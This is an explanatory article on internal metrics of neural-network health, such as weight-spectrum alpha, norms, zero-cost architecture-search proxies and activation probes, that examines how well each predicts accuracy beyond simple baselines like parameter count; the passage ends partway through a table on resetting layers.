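# Internal metrics of model health: weak validation, selective reporting and falsification

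## What is an internal metric of model health, and what should it be able to do?

An internal metric of model health is a number that researchers compute from a neural network's weights or activations and offer as a sign that the network has trained well, can still learn, or gives reliable answers. A behavioural measure such as test accuracy uses only the network's answers. Proposed internal metrics range from the overall size of the weights to the share of units that hardly respond to any input. Some proponents hope to use them to rank models without test data or to spot a bad training run before it fails.

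### Inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies it by a grid of weights, usually adds a constant to each result, and then applies a simple non-linear function. One common function, ReLU, replaces every negative value with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and each position in the list is a unit, or neuron.

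*An Investigation of the Weight Space to Monitor the Training Progress* (2020) sorts metrics by whether they use weights or activations. A unit's activation can change with its inputs even when its weights stay the same. For example, a ReLU unit with weights 0.5 and −0.3 that receives the inputs 2 and 1 has an activation of 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7. If the inputs are 1 and 2 instead, the sum is −0.1, which ReLU turns into zero. Anyone who has the model file can compute a weight-based metric. An activation-based metric also requires inputs, and its value depends on which inputs the researcher picks.

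Beam, Reflection's language model, has 501.3 billion parameters in 52 layers. Nobody can inspect that many numbers one at a time, so any internal metric has to reduce them to far fewer, which loses most of the information.

Training starts from random weights. An algorithm runs the network on examples from the training data, scores its errors with a single number (the loss), and calculates for each weight how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The list of those sensitivities is the gradient. The algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the whole process many times. Developers usually save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training.

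A network can do well on its training data by memorising it, so researchers keep back some examples, the test data, and measure its error on those. The generalisation gap is the network's error on new data minus its error on training data. If the error is 2% on the training data and 9% on the test data, the gap is 7 percentage points. A small gap doesn't prove that a network is good. An untrained network that guesses among ten categories is wrong about 90% of the time on both sets, so its gap is close to zero. Predicting the gap is therefore a different task from predicting test accuracy.

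### A term without an agreed meaning

"Model health" comes mostly from engineering practice, and engineers use it loosely. The model-health metrics in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) include activation statistics, the size of weights and gradients in each layer, and how evenly the model spreads its work over its 256 sub-networks. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which describes further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models, has a "training-health track" made up of the loss, the gradient's size, a count of undefined numbers and the share of the hardware's computing power in use. IBM's product documentation page *Model health monitor evaluations* uses health metrics to show how efficiently a deployed model processes transactions, and a badly trained model could do very well on these metrics.

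*ZERITH V2.5* (2026) assesses training health using gradient sizes, losses, sampling error and success in closed-loop trials, where the model's output drives a controller. It takes the more cautious approach of treating success in those trials as the primary criterion, because reconstructing one step well does not ensure a good ten-step trajectory.

As a working definition, model health is whatever property an internal metric should reveal, such as being well trained, able to keep learning or reliable. The term means little until someone names a target behaviour, which is an outcome they can measure without the metric, such as accuracy on a test set or the share of a model's answers that are false.

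### What people hope to gain by looking inside

Engineers want internal signals because the loss may show that something has gone wrong but not what. Schneider, Dangel and Hennig's *COCKPIT* compares watching only the training and test loss to debugging software without seeing its internal states. *MD tree* (2024) uses measurements of the loss landscape (how the loss varies as the weights change) to try to trace a failure to its source, such as the training settings, the amount of data or the size of the model.

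Another hope is that internal metrics can help people who use a network that somebody else trained, and who may have neither the training data nor a suitable test set. The open-source tool *WeightWatcher* analyses networks without either. Its developers say it can be used to predict test accuracies across models and to label single layers as over-trained or under-trained. *Weight Oracles* (2026) goes further and has a language model answer questions about a network from its weights: whether it is trained or random, how accurate it is, and whether it has dead neurons.

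An internal metric should also be able to give early warning. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) records four signals over the first rounds of training (loss, training accuracy, gradient noise and weight growth) and uses them to forecast final accuracy. Only the last two are internal in the strict sense, so a good forecast from all four together would not show whether the internal signals had contributed anything. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Model-Centric Diagnostics*, propose gradient size, confidence and similar readouts for choosing checkpoints and deciding when to stop training, but leave experimental validation to a later paper.

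Most of these hopes rest on five families of metric. Weight spectra describe how strongly each layer's grid of weights stretches its input in different directions. Their proponents judge the quality of training from how these strengths are distributed, without using any data.

Flatness and norms should predict how well a network does on new data. Flatness is how little the loss rises when the weights are disturbed. A norm is a measure of size, and *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) explains the two common ones. The L2 norm is the distance of the weights from the origin, so two weights of 3 and 4 have an L2 norm of 5. The spectral norm is the most a layer can change a vector that passes through it.

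Counts of inactive units and the rank of the activations (roughly, the number of independent directions they fill) should warn that a network is losing plasticity, its ability to learn new things. But Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the accurate measurement of plasticity itself an open research question in *Plasticine*, a software framework for comparing such metrics and the remedies for plasticity loss.

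The two remaining families, quality scores for sparse autoencoders and internal detectors of false answers, usually depend on a second model that researchers train on the activations of the model being studied.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an ordinary autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input) whose middle layer has more positions than the input and is constrained to stay mostly inactive. If activations have two numbers and the dictionary has four directions, (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), the SAE can rewrite the activation (5, 2) exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1), using two of the four features. Real dictionaries have thousands or millions of features, and researchers hope that each one stands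 for something a person can name. Quality scores measure how closely the SAE rebuilds the activations, how few features it needs, and how well a written description of a feature predicts when that feature will be active. High scores should mean that researchers have understood something about the network.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on a network's activations to predict a label. Many internal detectors of false answers are probes. Suppose a probe has two weights, 2 and −1. When the language model processes "Paris is in France", the two activations are 1.5 and 0.5, so the probe's score is 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5, which the logistic function converts to a 92% probability of "true". For "Paris is in Spain", the activations are 0.2 and 1.0, so the score is −0.6 and the probability is 35%. Such a detector could flag a doubtful answer before anyone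 relies on it.

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret on its own. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks how to tell whether a given accuracy is high or low, and reviews the comparisons that researchers have tried: always guessing the most common label, probing simpler representations of the words, and probing a randomised copy of the network. *Excess Separability* (2026) explains that some comparison is necessary because a flexible enough probe can recover any property that is computable from the input. A probe's failure is also weak evidence, since it shows only that a probe of that type could not read the property at that point in the network.

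### Scoring a metric

Two statistics turn up constantly in this literature. Rank correlation measures how far two orderings agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Suppose four models have metric values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and test accuracies of 61%, 74%, 70% and 88%. The metric ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4 and accuracy ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4. Spearman's rho works from the differences *d* between each model's two ranks:

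ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8

Kendall's tau counts pairs of models instead. The two orderings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Both values look respectable, but a meaningless metric would score at least this well one time in six, because four of the 24 possible orders of four models do. Papers should therefore report the number of models alongside a rank correlation.

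AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits detectors. It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. If a detector of false answers gives three false answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two true answers the scores 0.5 and 0.2, the false answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

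AUROC does not reflect how rare the positive cases are. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 might catch 90% of false answers while wrongly flagging 10% of true ones. If only 100 answers in 10,000 are false, it flags 90 false answers and 990 true ones, so only one flag in twelve is correct.

### Four claims that people run together

A paper's statement that a metric "tracks" or "reflects" some behaviour could mean any of four things, each of which needs different evidence. Medicine has faced a similar problem with blood tests and other markers of disease. *Criteria for evaluation of novel markers of cardiovascular risk* (Hlatky, Greenland and colleagues, 2009), written for the American Heart Association, sets out phases of evaluation that start with proof of concept and validation in independent populations, then test whether the marker adds information, and finally measure its effects on patients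 and cost.

The weakest claim about a metric is that it correlates with the target behaviour. To support it, a researcher needs to measure the metric and the behaviour separately on each model in a set, then report the correlation coefficient with its uncertainty. The result describes only those models, and it may reflect a confounder such as network size, if the larger networks have both higher metric values and better accuracy.

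To claim that the metric predicts the behaviour on new models, the researcher has to fix the formula, the settings and the direction of the effect, then test the metric on models that played no part in these choices. Ten checkpoints from one training run are a poor substitute for ten separately trained networks because they share almost everything. Researchers often skip testing on new models, both in machine learning and in other fields. *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action* (Petroaie, Cosovanu and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found 363 models for predicting cardiovascular disease in the general population, of which only 36% had been tested on outside data.

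A metric can pass that test and still be redundant. To show that it predicts better than a baseline, researchers need to test a simple predictor, such as parameter count, on new models with and without the metric added. The improvement is the metric's incremental value. In a medical example, Petroaie and colleagues report that in 58 cohorts, adding body-mass index or waist size to the conventional risk factors did not meaningfully improve prediction, although obesity is a recognised risk modifier.

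Even accurate prediction does not establish causation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If the activations in some layer predict refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but an earlier layer could still be driving both the activations and the refusal. To show that the activations influence refusal, the researcher has to replace them, leave the rest of the computation alone and see whether refusals change. Even then, the finding covers only the conditions tested. The experiment is harder to do cleanly with a metric that describes a whole network, such as the weight norm. Penalising large weights during training shrinks the norm but also changes much else about the network, so a convincing test would change the norm in several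 different ways and check that the behaviour changes with it each time.

C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation in the blood, predicts coronary heart disease but probably doesn't cause it. Petroaie and colleagues give a risk ratio of 1.33 for coronary heart disease for each standard deviation increase in measured protein. For people whose genes raise the protein, the ratio is 1.00, meaning no extra risk. Lowering the protein itself would probably achieve nothing, but measuring it can still help doctors find patients who would benefit from statins.

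The evidence a metric needs depends on how it will be used. Someone choosing between downloaded networks needs evidence that the metric predicts well on new models and improves on parameter count, but doesn't need evidence of causation. The same is true of someone using a metric as an alarm. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, accept probes for early detection and triage, but not as evidence of what a model uses or as a basis for judging its safety. An engineer who resets inactive units to try to restore a network's ability to learn does need evidence of causation, because a strong correlation would not justify the reset.

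## Why can a metric correlate with behaviour yet add nothing to a simple baseline?

An internal metric and a network's accuracy often rise together because both depend on something simpler, such as the network's size or how long it trained. Anyone who already knows that simpler quantity may learn nothing more from the metric. Chance can also produce a high correlation, especially when researchers try many metrics, but chance correlations tend to fade as the number of models grows. A misleading correlation can persist however many models are tested if it comes from a shared cause, from pooling different families of network, or from mixing broken networks with good ones.

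### Common causes

Larger networks tend to be more accurate, and some internal metrics rise with size only because they are sums over all the weights, so these metrics can correlate with accuracy. Training length can produce the same kind of correlation among checkpoints from one run. If the weight norm grows throughout training while test accuracy climbs from 40% to 90%, the two will correlate strongly. But the number of training steps will predict accuracy about as well, and it can be known without examining the weights.

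Partial correlation measures how much of a relationship remains after allowing for a third quantity. It uses the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely points follow a straight line. With M for the metric, A for accuracy and S for size, the formula is:

r(MA|S) = (r(MA) − r(MS) × r(SA)) / √((1 − r(MS)²) × (1 − r(SA)²))

The product r(MS) × r(SA) is the correlation that the metric and accuracy would have if size were the only link between them. The numerator subtracts this product, and the denominator rescales the remainder to the range −1 to 1.

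Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.76 with accuracy and 0.95 with size, and size has a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy. The partial correlation between the metric and accuracy, with size held fixed, is zero because its numerator is 0.76 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 0. In a linear regression, size alone explains 0.80², or 64%, of the variance in accuracy, and the metric alone explains 58%. Together they still explain 64%, because the best linear model gives the metric a weight of zero. But size still has a partial correlation of 0.38 with accuracy when the metric is held fixed.

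The raw correlation is therefore a poor guide to usefulness. If the metric's correlation with accuracy rose from 0.76 to 0.80, the same as size's, adding the metric to size would raise the explained variance by less than 2 percentage points. A second metric that correlated at only 0.30 with accuracy, but not at all with size, would raise it by 9 points.

Incremental value is the improvement in prediction from adding the metric to the baseline. Researchers have to measure it on networks that weren't used in the fitting, because adding any variable to a linear regression, even random numbers, can't worsen the fit to the original data and nearly always improves it slightly.

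A partial correlation of zero rules out only a linear contribution. The metric might still improve predictions for small networks and worsen them for large ones. A badly chosen baseline can also make a redundant metric look useful. If accuracy levels off as networks grow, a straight line in parameter count will fit poorly, and a metric that is just the logarithm of size will seem to add something. The researcher should try the logarithm in the baseline first.

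### Pooled families and mixed quality

Suppose three shallow networks have metric values of 1, 2 and 3 and accuracies of 64%, 62% and 60%, while three deep networks have metric values of 4, 5 and 6 and accuracies of 84%, 82% and 80%. Within each group, accuracy falls as the metric rises, but across all six networks the correlation is +0.79. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Anyone who used the pooled correlation to choose among the deep networks would pick the worst one.

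Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found that pooling groups of networks can reverse a metric's correlation with accuracy. They studied about 150 trained image classifiers in groups of equal depth. Networks within a group differed mainly in training settings such as batch size. One metric, alpha, describes the shape of a layer's weight spectrum and should be lower in better networks. Among 54 networks trained on photographs of house numbers, alpha fell as accuracy rose within each depth group, but rose with accuracy when the groups were pooled. The logarithm of the spectral norm rose with accuracy within each group, with one possible exception, but fell as accuracy rose when the groups were pooled. The other 96 networks, trained on a different dataset, showed no reversal for either metric.

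Martin and Mahoney developed alpha, and the within-group results favour it, but the right way to group the networks depends on the purpose. An engineer tuning the settings of one design needs the trend within a depth group, while somebody choosing between downloaded networks of different depths needs a metric that also works across groups.

Mixing very bad networks with very good ones can inflate a metric's correlation with accuracy. Suppose 50 of 100 networks failed to train and have accuracies near 10%, while the other 50 have accuracies between 90% and 94%. If a metric gives every working network a higher value than every failed one, but orders the networks at random within each group, its Spearman's rho will average about 0.75 and its Kendall's tau about 0.5. Among the 50 working networks, the only ones anyone would consider using, its expected correlation is zero. The metric only separates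 working networks from failed ones, and the training loss would do that just as well.

Removing the bad networks from the test set lowers even a good metric's correlation with accuracy. If a metric and accuracy are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.75, the correlation among the most accurate 5% of networks is only about 0.39. A lower correlation among the best networks is therefore weak evidence against a metric unless the baseline's correlation falls less.

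### Scores for untrained networks

Neural architecture search allows an unusually thorough test of these problems. White, Safari and colleagues (2022) define it in *Neural Architecture Search* as automating the design of network architectures, meaning the arrangement of layers and operations. The set of permitted designs, called the search space, can hold from a few thousand designs to more than 10²⁰, so training every candidate is often impossible. A zero-cost proxy is a score that researchers compute from an untrained network, usually in seconds, to estimate how accurate it would be after training, relative to other designs. Several research groups have trained thousands of designs and published the accuracies, so anyone can check a new proxy without training the networks again. They can also use the parameter count as a baseline, since it is known before training.

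One well-known proxy, Synflow, takes four steps:

1. Replace every weight in the untrained network with its absolute value.
2. Feed in an input made entirely of ones.
3. Add up the network's outputs to get a single number, R.
4. Multiply each weight by the gradient of R with respect to that weight, and add up the products.

*Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (Li, Hoang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such proxies, gives the last step as Σ⟨θ, ∇L⟩. The sum runs over layers, θ is a layer's weights, and L is R for Synflow. The calculation uses no real data or labels.

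A small example shows why the score rises with network size. Suppose a network has two inputs, one hidden layer and one output, and every weight is 0.5. With two hidden units, four paths lead from the inputs to the output, and each contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so R is 1. The products within each layer add up to R, so the two layers give a score of 2. With four hidden units, there are eight paths, R is 2 and the score is 4. The number of weights also doubles, from 6 to 12.

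Real networks usually start with smaller weights in wider layers, which slows this growth without cancelling it. *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in calling Synflow "essentially a smooth parameter counter", which is a little too strong because an extra layer multiplies the number of paths instead of adding to it. Two networks with the same number of parameters can therefore have very different scores.

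### Thirteen proxies on 28 tasks

Krishnakumar, White and colleagues (2022), in *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero*, computed 13 proxies on 28 combinations of search space and task. They classed four as baselines, including the number of parameters and FLOPs (the arithmetic operations a network needs to process an input). For each combination, they measured the rank correlation between each proxy and validation accuracy across up to 1,000 randomly drawn designs.

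FLOPs and a proxy called nwot had the highest correlations overall. Nwot measures how differently an untrained network's ReLU units respond to different inputs. Several other proxies did well on NAS-Bench-201, a popular search space of 15,625 designs, but not elsewhere. Two of them, snip and grasp, did worse on average than parameter count and FLOPs on the other benchmarks. On some tasks, such as reconstructing an image or predicting the layout of a room, the proxies did poorly on average.

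Much of nwot's success comes from its correlation with network size. On NAS-Bench-301, another search space, Krishnakumar and colleagues report that nwot has a correlation of 0.49 with accuracy and 0.95 with parameter count. Parameter count has a correlation of 0.47 with accuracy. These values give a partial correlation of about 0.16 between nwot and accuracy, controlling for parameter count. Parameter count alone explains 22% of the variance in accuracy, and adding nwot raises this to about 24%. Synflow has a lower correlation with parameter count, 0.57 and 0.62 in the two search spaces for which they report it.

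They also tried to remove such biases by dividing each proxy by the biasing quantity plus a constant, chosen so that the proxy's correlation with that quantity fell to about zero. For nwot on NAS-Bench-301, the biasing quantity was the number of convolutions, which have weights, minus the number of pooling operations, which have none. The correction cut nwot's correlation with accuracy from 0.49 to 0.03. It seems to have removed useful information as well as bias, because nwot's partial correlation with accuracy, controlling for the biasing quantity, is about 0.25.

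Synflow did far better. Removing its bias towards cells (the repeated building blocks of a design) with more operations only lowered its correlation with accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 categories, from 0.68 to 0.64. The partial correlation is almost the same, at 0.62. So Synflow adds something to a count of operations. This doesn't show that it adds as much to a count of parameters, since the two counts correlate at only 0.29 on that benchmark.

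The parameter count also does well outside these benchmarks. In their survey, Li and colleagues compared proxies on 200 convolutional networks and 100 vision transformers, all trained on the large image dataset ImageNet. In both groups, parameter count and FLOPs correlated more strongly with accuracy than the other proxies did. Their explanation is that most proxies measure either how complex a function the network can represent or how easily it trains, whereas in these benchmarks the parameter count reflects both.

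### Where proxies beat the parameter count

In *ZiCo*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) presented what they called the first proxy to work consistently better than parameter count. For each weight, ZiCo divides the average size of the gradient by its standard deviation across batches of data, so the score is high when gradients are large and vary little. It sums these ratios within each layer, takes the logarithm of each sum, and adds the results across layers. Because of the sum within each layer, a layer with more weights tends to score higher, so ZiCo partly reflects network size.

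On NAS-Bench-201, ZiCo's rank correlations with accuracy were 0.79 to 0.81 across three datasets, against 0.69 to 0.75 for parameter count. This lead is evidence of incremental value. If a metric has a higher correlation with accuracy than size does, its partial correlation controlling for size must be positive in that sample, because r(MS) × r(SA) can't exceed r(SA) when size and accuracy are positively correlated. But a metric with a lower correlation than size may still add to it, as the metric with a correlation of 0.30 did. Much of the argument over whether proxies "beat" parameter count therefore doesn't settle whether they are useful alongside it.

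ZiCo's most dramatic result comes from a search for an ImageNet classifier limited to 450 million FLOPs. The network ZiCo selected reached 78.1% accuracy after training, while the one with the most parameters reached 63.5%. This gap probably overstates ZiCo's usual advantage. The later survey, which has the same first author, reports a similar search with a limit of 600 million FLOPs and shorter training. There the network chosen by parameter count reached 72.9%. It beat the networks chosen by Synflow and three other proxies, and was within 1 point of the best proxy's choice.

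Yang and colleagues retested ZiCo and many other proxies in 2026. The table gives average rank correlations with accuracy in four search spaces. The last column shows results for their own method, which combines five equally weighted scores, including parameter count and Synflow.

| Search space | What varies | Parameter count | Synflow | ZiCo | Five scores combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | Structure | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
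| NAS-Bench-101 | Structure | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| TransNAS-Bench-101 | Structure | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| NATS-Bench, size version | Layer widths | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that no single proxy robustly beats parameter count, but in their results ZiCo beats it on all ten combinations of search space and dataset or task that they report separately. The smallest lead, 0.728 against 0.723, is within the noise, so ZiCo could fairly be described as never clearly worse than parameter count and often better.

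But a better ranking doesn't always lead to a better choice. Yang and colleagues also used each proxy to choose a network from samples of 3,000 NAS-Bench-201 designs. The networks chosen using ZiCo and those chosen using parameter count had the same average accuracy on each of the three datasets. On CIFAR-100 this was 70.73%, while the best available was 73.37%. Presumably both methods ranked the same large designs highest.

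Proxies are most likely to improve on parameter counts and FLOPs when networks vary little in size or when a project has already fixed its computing budget. In the survey by Li and colleagues, six proxies did slightly better than parameters and FLOPs among variants of MobileNet-v2, a family of networks designed for phones and other small devices. Several also did better among the most accurate 5% of designs on some benchmarks. Almost every correlation was weaker in that top group, including those of parameters and FLOPs. The range effect explains some of the drop, but the drop still matters because people run a search to find the best designs and have little use for a correct ranking of the bad ones.

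Combining proxies has produced larger gains. Krishnakumar and colleagues trained a predictor of CIFAR-100 accuracy on 100 designs from NAS-Bench-201 and tested it on 1,000 others. The predictor reached a rank correlation of 0.640 when given only a description of each design's structure, and 0.908 when all 13 proxies were added. The 13 include parameters and FLOPs, so this doesn't isolate what the other proxies contribute. Parameter count alone has a rank correlation of about 0.73 on the same benchmark, which suggests that the other proxies contribute a lot, but a proper test would train the same predictor on parameters and FLOPs alone.

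Proxies that largely repeat each other add little. *ZAPS* (Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun, 2026) found a correlation of 0.996 between FLOPs and parameter count on NAS-Bench-201. Its search method admits a proxy only if its correlation with every proxy already chosen is below 0.85. After training 200 of the 15,625 designs, the method had found 52.3% of the 100 best for CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten categories. Without this limit, the share was 11 to 13 percentage points lower.

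Removing size from a proxy can make it a worse predictor, because size is itself useful information. When Yang and colleagues removed the part of their structural scores that parameter count could predict, the correlation of their combined ranking on NAS-Bench-201 fell from 0.92 to 0.82. But a combination of scores doesn't always beat size alone. Their five-score ranking did worse than parameter count when only layer widths varied, and also on a benchmark of vision transformers, where its average correlation was 0.37, compared with 0.45 for parameter count.

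## Can the weights alone show whether a model is well trained?

The best-known way to judge a network from its weights alone uses a number, alpha, that describes how unevenly each layer stretches its input. Its developers found that more accurate networks tend to have lower values, and they consider values from about 2 to 6 a sign of good training. Alpha usually falls within that range for trained layers and outside it for random ones. But the main results supporting alpha don't include a comparison with depth or parameter count. Later experiments also produced accurate networks with values far above the range and failed networks with values inside it.

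### From a weight matrix to alpha

A layer's grid of weights, W, stretches its input more in some directions than in others. If a layer triples the first number it receives and leaves the second unchanged, its stretch factors are 3 and 1. The squares of these factors, 9 and 1, are the eigenvalues of the matrix WᵀW, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 512 eigenvalues.

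Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, explain how the WeightWatcher tool turns these eigenvalues into alpha:

1. Divide WᵀW by the number of rows in W and compute the eigenvalues, λ.
2. Choose a cut-off, λmin, and keep only the eigenvalues above it, which form the tail of the distribution.
3. Fit a power law to the tail, so that the density of eigenvalues is proportional to λ^(−α) up to the largest eigenvalue, λmax.
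4. Repeat with other cut-offs and keep the one whose fitted curve lies closest to the actual eigenvalues.

Each time λ doubles, the density falls to a quarter if alpha is 2 and to a sixteenth if alpha is 4. A low alpha therefore means a heavy tail, in which a few eigenvalues are far larger than the rest.

The standard formula for the fit is:

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ / λmin)

where n is the number of eigenvalues in the tail. Suppose one layer's tail has the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8, and another's has 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. With a cut-off of 1, the first layer has an alpha of 1.96 and the second 4.12. Doubling every eigenvalue and the cut-off changes neither result, because the formula uses only ratios. But raising the first layer's cut-off to 2, which leaves 2, 4 and 8, lifts its alpha from 1.96 to 2.44. Four eigenvalues are far too few in practice, and a common rule of thumb is to have at least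 50.

Most image classifiers use convolutional layers, which require another choice because each holds a stack of matrices instead of one. Martin and colleagues considered three ways to extract eigenvalues from the stack and picked the fastest.

The theory behind alpha, heavy-tailed self-regularisation, borrows from statistical physics. In a layer of independent random weights, nearly all the eigenvalues lie below a calculable limit. The theory's developers argue that training builds up correlations among the weights, which push some eigenvalues past this limit and produce a heavy tail. "Self-regularisation" refers to their idea that training restrains a network's complexity even without an added penalty for large weights. They expect better networks to have lower values of alpha, with the best layers near 2.

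*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) gives the usual interpretation of alpha: a layer with a value between 2 and 6 is well trained, one above 6 is undertrained, and one below 2 has overfitted or memorised its data. Martin and colleagues expect values between 2 and 4 in well-trained networks. They warn that a value far above 6 may mean that a power law fits the layer poorly, so a high alpha may not indicate a badly trained layer.

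Researchers grade a whole network by averaging alpha over its layers. In their analysis of the contest networks, Martin and Mahoney left out every layer with an alpha of 8 or more, because such a layer either fits a power law badly or looks random. This removes the layers that the theory rates worst, so a network with several untrained layers could still get a good average.

A variant called weighted alpha multiplies each layer's alpha by the logarithm of that layer's largest eigenvalue before averaging, so it reflects both the shape of the spectrum and the size of the weights.

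### Tests on downloaded networks

In a 2021 study in *Nature Communications*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney downloaded public networks, computed metrics from the weights, and compared the results with accuracies that other people had reported. They did no training themselves. Their baselines were the average log spectral norm and the average log Frobenius norm. The Frobenius norm is the L2 norm of all the weights in a layer.

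The table shows how well three metrics ranked image classifiers from four series, measured by the absolute value of Kendall's tau. In every case, lower metric values went with higher accuracy.

| Series | Networks | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, larger collection | 19 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
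| DenseNet | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The VGG count is probably a misprint, since the accompanying plot covers eight networks and the tau values fit eight better than six.

Weighted alpha beats both norms only in the collection of 19 ResNets. The perfect scores elsewhere are limited evidence. A random ordering of four DenseNets would be correct one time in 24. The five ResNets have 18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers, and each is more accurate than the one before, so counting the layers also gives a perfect tau. These results show that weighted alpha correlates with accuracy within a series, but not that it adds information about accuracy beyond depth. Martin and colleagues advise caution in comparing very different architectures.

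Comparing the language models GPT and GPT2-small, its successor at OpenAI, is more informative because they have the same number of layers, but GPT2-small was trained on more and better data. In GPT, some layers have alphas as high as 12. In GPT2-small, every layer is at or below 6 and the average is lower, as the theory predicts. Both norms and weighted alpha wrongly rank GPT as better. Weighted alpha is 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT2-small.

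Martin and colleagues attribute this failure to unusually small norms in some of GPT's layers, which pull weighted alpha down. They recommend plain alpha for telling well-trained networks from poorly trained ones, and weighted alpha for ranking networks that are all well trained. Somebody with an unfamiliar network would therefore have to know whether it was well trained before choosing a metric. Plain alpha is also little help in ranking the larger GPT-2 models, averaging 3.82 for the medium model, 3.97 for the large and 3.81 for the extra-large.

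The alphas of single layers don't always agree with the network's accuracy either. Martin and colleagues examined a small ResNet before and after compression. The original was slightly more accurate, at 91.45% against 91.02%, and had a lower average alpha. But two of its layers had alphas far above 6, while the compressed version had none that high.

The study's broadest comparison covers 108 of more than 400 networks, in 17 architectures. It is weaker evidence than its breadth suggests, because Martin and colleagues included only architectures with at least five networks and a positive correlation between the metric and test error. Leaving out the failures can make any metric look good. If a researcher used random numbers as the metric for many groups of five networks and discarded every group with a tau of zero or less, the remaining groups would have an average tau of 0.4.

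The printed averages can't be right either. For weighted alpha, the mean tau is given as 3.86 and the mean R² (the share of variance explained) as 3.89, but neither statistic can exceed 1. The same figures appear in the journal version of *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*. Until someone recomputes the averages with all the architectures included, this comparison is not evidence for or against alpha.

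The contest networks provide better evidence, because plain alpha fell as test accuracy rose even within groups of equal depth. Training accuracy, the obvious alternative, would often have been misleading, because in several groups the networks with higher training accuracy did worse on test data. Martin and Mahoney also found that pooling the groups reversed the correlation for plain alpha but not for weighted alpha. But some groups mixed layers of different widths, so network size may still explain part of the correlation. The networks also differed in settings such as weight decay, a penalty on large weights that acts directly on the spectrum, so anyone who knew those settings might not have needed alpha.

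### Rescaling the weights

Mason-Williams and colleagues give a simple argument against metrics that depend on the size of the weights. Suppose a hidden ReLU unit has an activation of 0.7 and an outgoing weight of 2, so it contributes 1.4 to the output. If we multiply all its incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the activation becomes 7 and the contribution is still 1.4. Rescaling a whole hidden layer this way doesn't change the network's answers, but it makes the eigenvalues of the first weight matrix 100 times larger and those of the second 100 times smaller.

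A layer's norm or weighted alpha can therefore take almost any value while the network behaves the same. Dinh and colleagues had earlier used the same approach against measures of flatness. Plain alpha is unaffected because it depends only on the ratios between eigenvalues.

Mason-Williams and colleagues add that averaging over the layers does not change this conclusion. This is wrong for the logarithmic norms in the *Nature Communications* study, because the logarithm of the first layer's norm rises by as much as the second's falls, so the average stays the same. The average weighted alpha does change, unless both layers have the same alpha. If their alphas are 4 and 3, the tenfold rescaling adds 4 × 2 for the first layer and subtracts 3 × 2 for the second (using base-10 logarithms), which raises the average by 1.

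The averaged norms are still vulnerable in networks with batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's activations. In these networks, enlarging one layer's weights raises the norms but leaves the network's answers essentially the same, even without adjusting the next layer.

The argument shows that these metrics don't measure what a network computes. They might still rank ordinary networks well, because ordinary training doesn't rescale layers by arbitrary amounts.

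### Resetting a layer

To test plain alpha, Mason-Williams and colleagues needed another way to change a network's weights without changing its behaviour much. They used an earlier finding that some layers of a trained network are "robust", meaning that resetting them does little harm, while others are "critical".

They trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each network had five hidden layers of 512 units, and so six layers of weights. Average test accuracy was 96.8%, and the average alpha of every layer was between 2 and 6. They then reset one layer at a time, either by restoring the weights it had before training or drawing new random weights from the same distribution.

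| Layer | Alpha after training | Accuracy change with original starting weights (points) | Answers unchanged with starting weights | Accuracy change with new random weights (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | −39.9 | 57% | −86.9 |
| 2 | 4.2 | −6.3 | 92% | −86.7 |
| 3 | 4.1 | −1.9 | 96% | −86.6 |
| 4 | 4.1 | −1.4 | 97% | −87.4 |
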